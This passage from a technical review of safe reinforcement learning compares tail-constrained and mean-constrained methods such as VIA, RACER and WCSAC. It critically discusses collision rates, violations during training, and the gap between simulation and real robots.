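| Method | Constraint | Collisions | Mean cost | States passing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
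| RCPO | Mean | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | Tail | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | Tail | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the fewest collisions, but the type of constraint doesn't explain the ranking. The two mean-constrained methods had collision rates of 4% and 36%, and the three tail-constrained methods ranged from 1.7% to 24%. VIA's lead over RCPO is also small, at 1.7% to 4%. With five seeds and ten start-goal pairs, RCPO's rate would be two collisions in 50 episodes.

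The cost signal may be part of the problem. A collision ends the episode, so it also stops the cost from growing. A robot that spent three steps in the danger zone and then crashed in every episode would have a CVaR of about 4 at any α, well within the budget of 10. But a robot that moved slowly and safely past an obstacle at 0.45 metres for 20 steps would exceed the budget. Near misses are useful as a cost only if limiting them also limits accidents, and with this budget the constraint alone didn't guarantee that.

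He and colleagues also varied α within VIA, which is a better test of tail weighting than the comparison between methods. The collision rate was 12% at α = 0.9, 10% at α = 0.5 and 1.7% at α = 0.1, and the success rate rose from 86% to 98.3%. They explain that avoiding danger and reaching the goal go together in this task. But VIA adjusts its safety weight using the mean cost plus the value at risk, which increases as α gets smaller. A smaller α therefore also makes the constraint on mean cost stricter, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of tail weighting.

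### Violations during training

In a simulator, violations during training do no real harm. An agent that exactly met a budget of 15 per 1,000 steps throughout a run of three million steps would spend 45,000 steps in hazards. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps on PointGoal1, which would allow 112,500 steps in hazards at a budget of 25. In practice, agents usually exceed these totals because they have not learned where the hazards are when training starts.

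A method can therefore produce a safe final policy without being safe during training. Yang and colleagues chose an algorithm that reuses stored experience partly because it needs fewer interactions with the environment, and so fewer unsafe ones. Even so, a method that needs millions of steps can't learn from scratch on a machine that breaks when it crashes.

The 45,000 violations during training are harmless if they all happen in simulation. An engineer can train the policy there, test it, and copy it to the robot without further learning, so only the final policy's behaviour matters. But this requires a realistic simulator, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many real problems don't have one.

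### From a simulator to a real robot

He and colleagues copied VIA's policy from simulation to a Jackal robot in a laboratory with the same layout. Over 500 trials, the collision rate was 8.0%, compared with 1.7% in simulation, and the success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. They attribute the drop to physical difficulties such as sensor noise and delays in the robot's response.

A 90% success rate is respectable for a policy that had never controlled a real robot. But collisions increased almost fivefold in a room built to match the simulator, which shows that a low violation rate in simulation is a poor estimate of the rate on hardware. He and colleagues report no collision rate for any other method on the Jackal, so the trials also can't show that the tail constraint helped.

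Before these trials, they had tried to anticipate sensor errors with a form of verification. For each state the robot visited, a program did the following:

1. It calculated bounds on every action the policy network could choose if each of its inputs were wrong by up to 0.01.
2. It picked nine actions from within those bounds, including the extremes.
3. It simulated the robot's movement for one control step under each action, and passed the state if none of them led to a collision.

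The bounds in the first step are mathematically guaranteed. The rest is a sampled test of one step at a time, which He et al. say doesn't prove the whole system safe. The method also restricts the policy to a very small network, and checking one trajectory takes almost four minutes.

Average cost and the verification score can rank policies differently. RCPO had a lower mean cost than VIA, but fewer of its states passed verification, which is a good reason to report more than average cost. But the score is not a good substitute for counting collisions. TD3, which had no constraint, scored higher than RCPO but crashed almost four times as often. On the real robot, VIA scored 99.2%, almost the same as its 99.1% in simulation, even though its collision rate had risen to 8%.

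One reason is that the score averages over states, and a trajectory contains about 90 of them, so at 99.1% nearly one state per trajectory still fails the check. Another reason is that the check allows for small observation errors but not for delays, which He and colleagues name as one cause of the worse performance on the Jackal.

### Learning on a real car

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) dropped the assumption of free resets and trained a tenth-scale car in the real world. The car had to drive a figure-eight course as fast as possible, and its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint. A person had to intervene only after a serious failure, such as a high-speed crash or a rollover.

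RACER has no separate cost and no budget. A crash simply leads to a low return, and the policy maximises the CVaR of the return, so it pays most attention to the worst outcomes the critic predicts. The method has two more parts that help during training:

- Several critics each predict a full distribution of returns, and the program pools their predictions. If they disagree because the car has little experience of a situation, the pooled distribution gets a longer bad tail.
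- The car starts with a low speed limit. The program raises it only when the predicted CVaR suggests that going faster is safe.

Pooling the critics' predictions makes CVaR sensitive to a single pessimistic critic. Suppose nine critics predict a return of 100 and one predicts a crash with a return of 0. The pooled mean is 90, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. In a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one critic had predicted the danger, so the mean prediction stayed high while the CVaR dropped sharply.

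Tail weighting based on disagreement among critics can make an agent cautious in unfamiliar situations, even if it has never violated a constraint. This partly addresses the problem of rare events, provided that the critics do disagree in those situations. Tail weighting doesn't have this role in WCSAC, whose critic estimates only how much the outcome varies, not how little the agent knows.

On the real car, RACER failed twice during training, and a system based on SAC failed four times. That is a reduction of exactly half, although the paper's introduction says more than half. Two of the SAC system's failures happened at more than 2 metres per second, and none of RACER's did. RACER also ended up 14% faster, at 3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92.

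These numbers are too small to show much by themselves. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time. We would expect a car that starts slowly to avoid high-speed failures, so their absence may be due more to the speed limit than to the CVaR objective.

The simulations provide better evidence. Stachowicz and Levine trained each method for 250,000 steps with five seeds, on flat and bumpy ground, and counted how often the car rolled over. SAC-Constrain is SAC with an adjustable penalty on failures. Each cell gives the number of failures during training and the final speed in metres per second.

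| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 / 5.87 | 363 / 4.23 |
| SAC-Constrain | 273 / 5.93 | 315 / 4.24 |
| WCSAC | 253 / 2.33 | 445 / 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 / 6.81 | 100 / 4.59 |
| RACER without uncertainty from critics | 122 / 6.10 | 165 / 4.60 |
| RACER without changing speed limits | 108 / 6.92 | 152 / 4.67 |

RACER had over 70% fewer failures than SAC on both surfaces and was faster. Removing either of its added components increased its failures by about half or more, but both reduced versions still failed less than half as often as SAC.

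Stachowicz and Levine also varied α. Failures became rarer as α fell, and at about α = 0.1 the car was faster and much safer than with a risk-neutral version of the same method. Performance dropped sharply only at α = 0.05 and below. This is some of the strongest evidence for tail weighting, because the algorithm stays the same and the more cautious agent does the task better. However, α also controls how quickly the speed limit rises, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the CVaR penalty.

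WCSAC did badly in the same simulations. On bumpy ground it failed more often than unconstrained SAC, and on flat ground its final speed averaged 2.33, with a standard deviation of 3.03 across runs. Stachowicz and Levine attribute this to unstable training of the Gaussian critic. Their description suggests that their version predicted the distribution of return rather than that of a separate safety cost, so it was probably not the published algorithm.

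RACER depends on a safe starting point, in this case driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine argue that many robots have a similar starting point, even if only standing still, but accept that some tasks don't. They say they aimed to make failures rarer, not to provide the true safety constraint a full-size autonomous car would need. Even RACER's 69 simulated rollovers would be a lot for one real vehicle.

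### Problems that meet the conditions

The benchmark conditions are normal in much of engineering, though unrealistic for a robot in an unfamiliar building. A factory may have a fixed layout, sensors on every machine, written limits on speed and temperature, and a simulator that engineers have checked against years of records. Minor breaches of those limits may happen every day. Training a policy in simulation and then freezing it is a sensible approach in such a setting.

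The results on speed limits should carry over best to real machines, where keeping a measurable quantity within a steady limit is much the same problem. On HalfCheetah, several agents kept the tail cost at zero with a high return. The results of *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on random layouts could also carry over to a warehouse that changes from day to day. Those agents trained for five million steps, which is feasible in a good simulator.

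The relation between mean and tail budgets holds wherever costs can't be negative, so engineers can use it outside Safety Gym. Accurate critics should also matter elsewhere, because a critic that underestimates cost will distort the safety weight in any environment.

The measured violation rates do not transfer to a real machine, because they depend on the layout, the cost function and the simulator. An engineer would have to measure them again there, and the number of trials limits what such a test can show. With 500 trials, an 8% collision rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.
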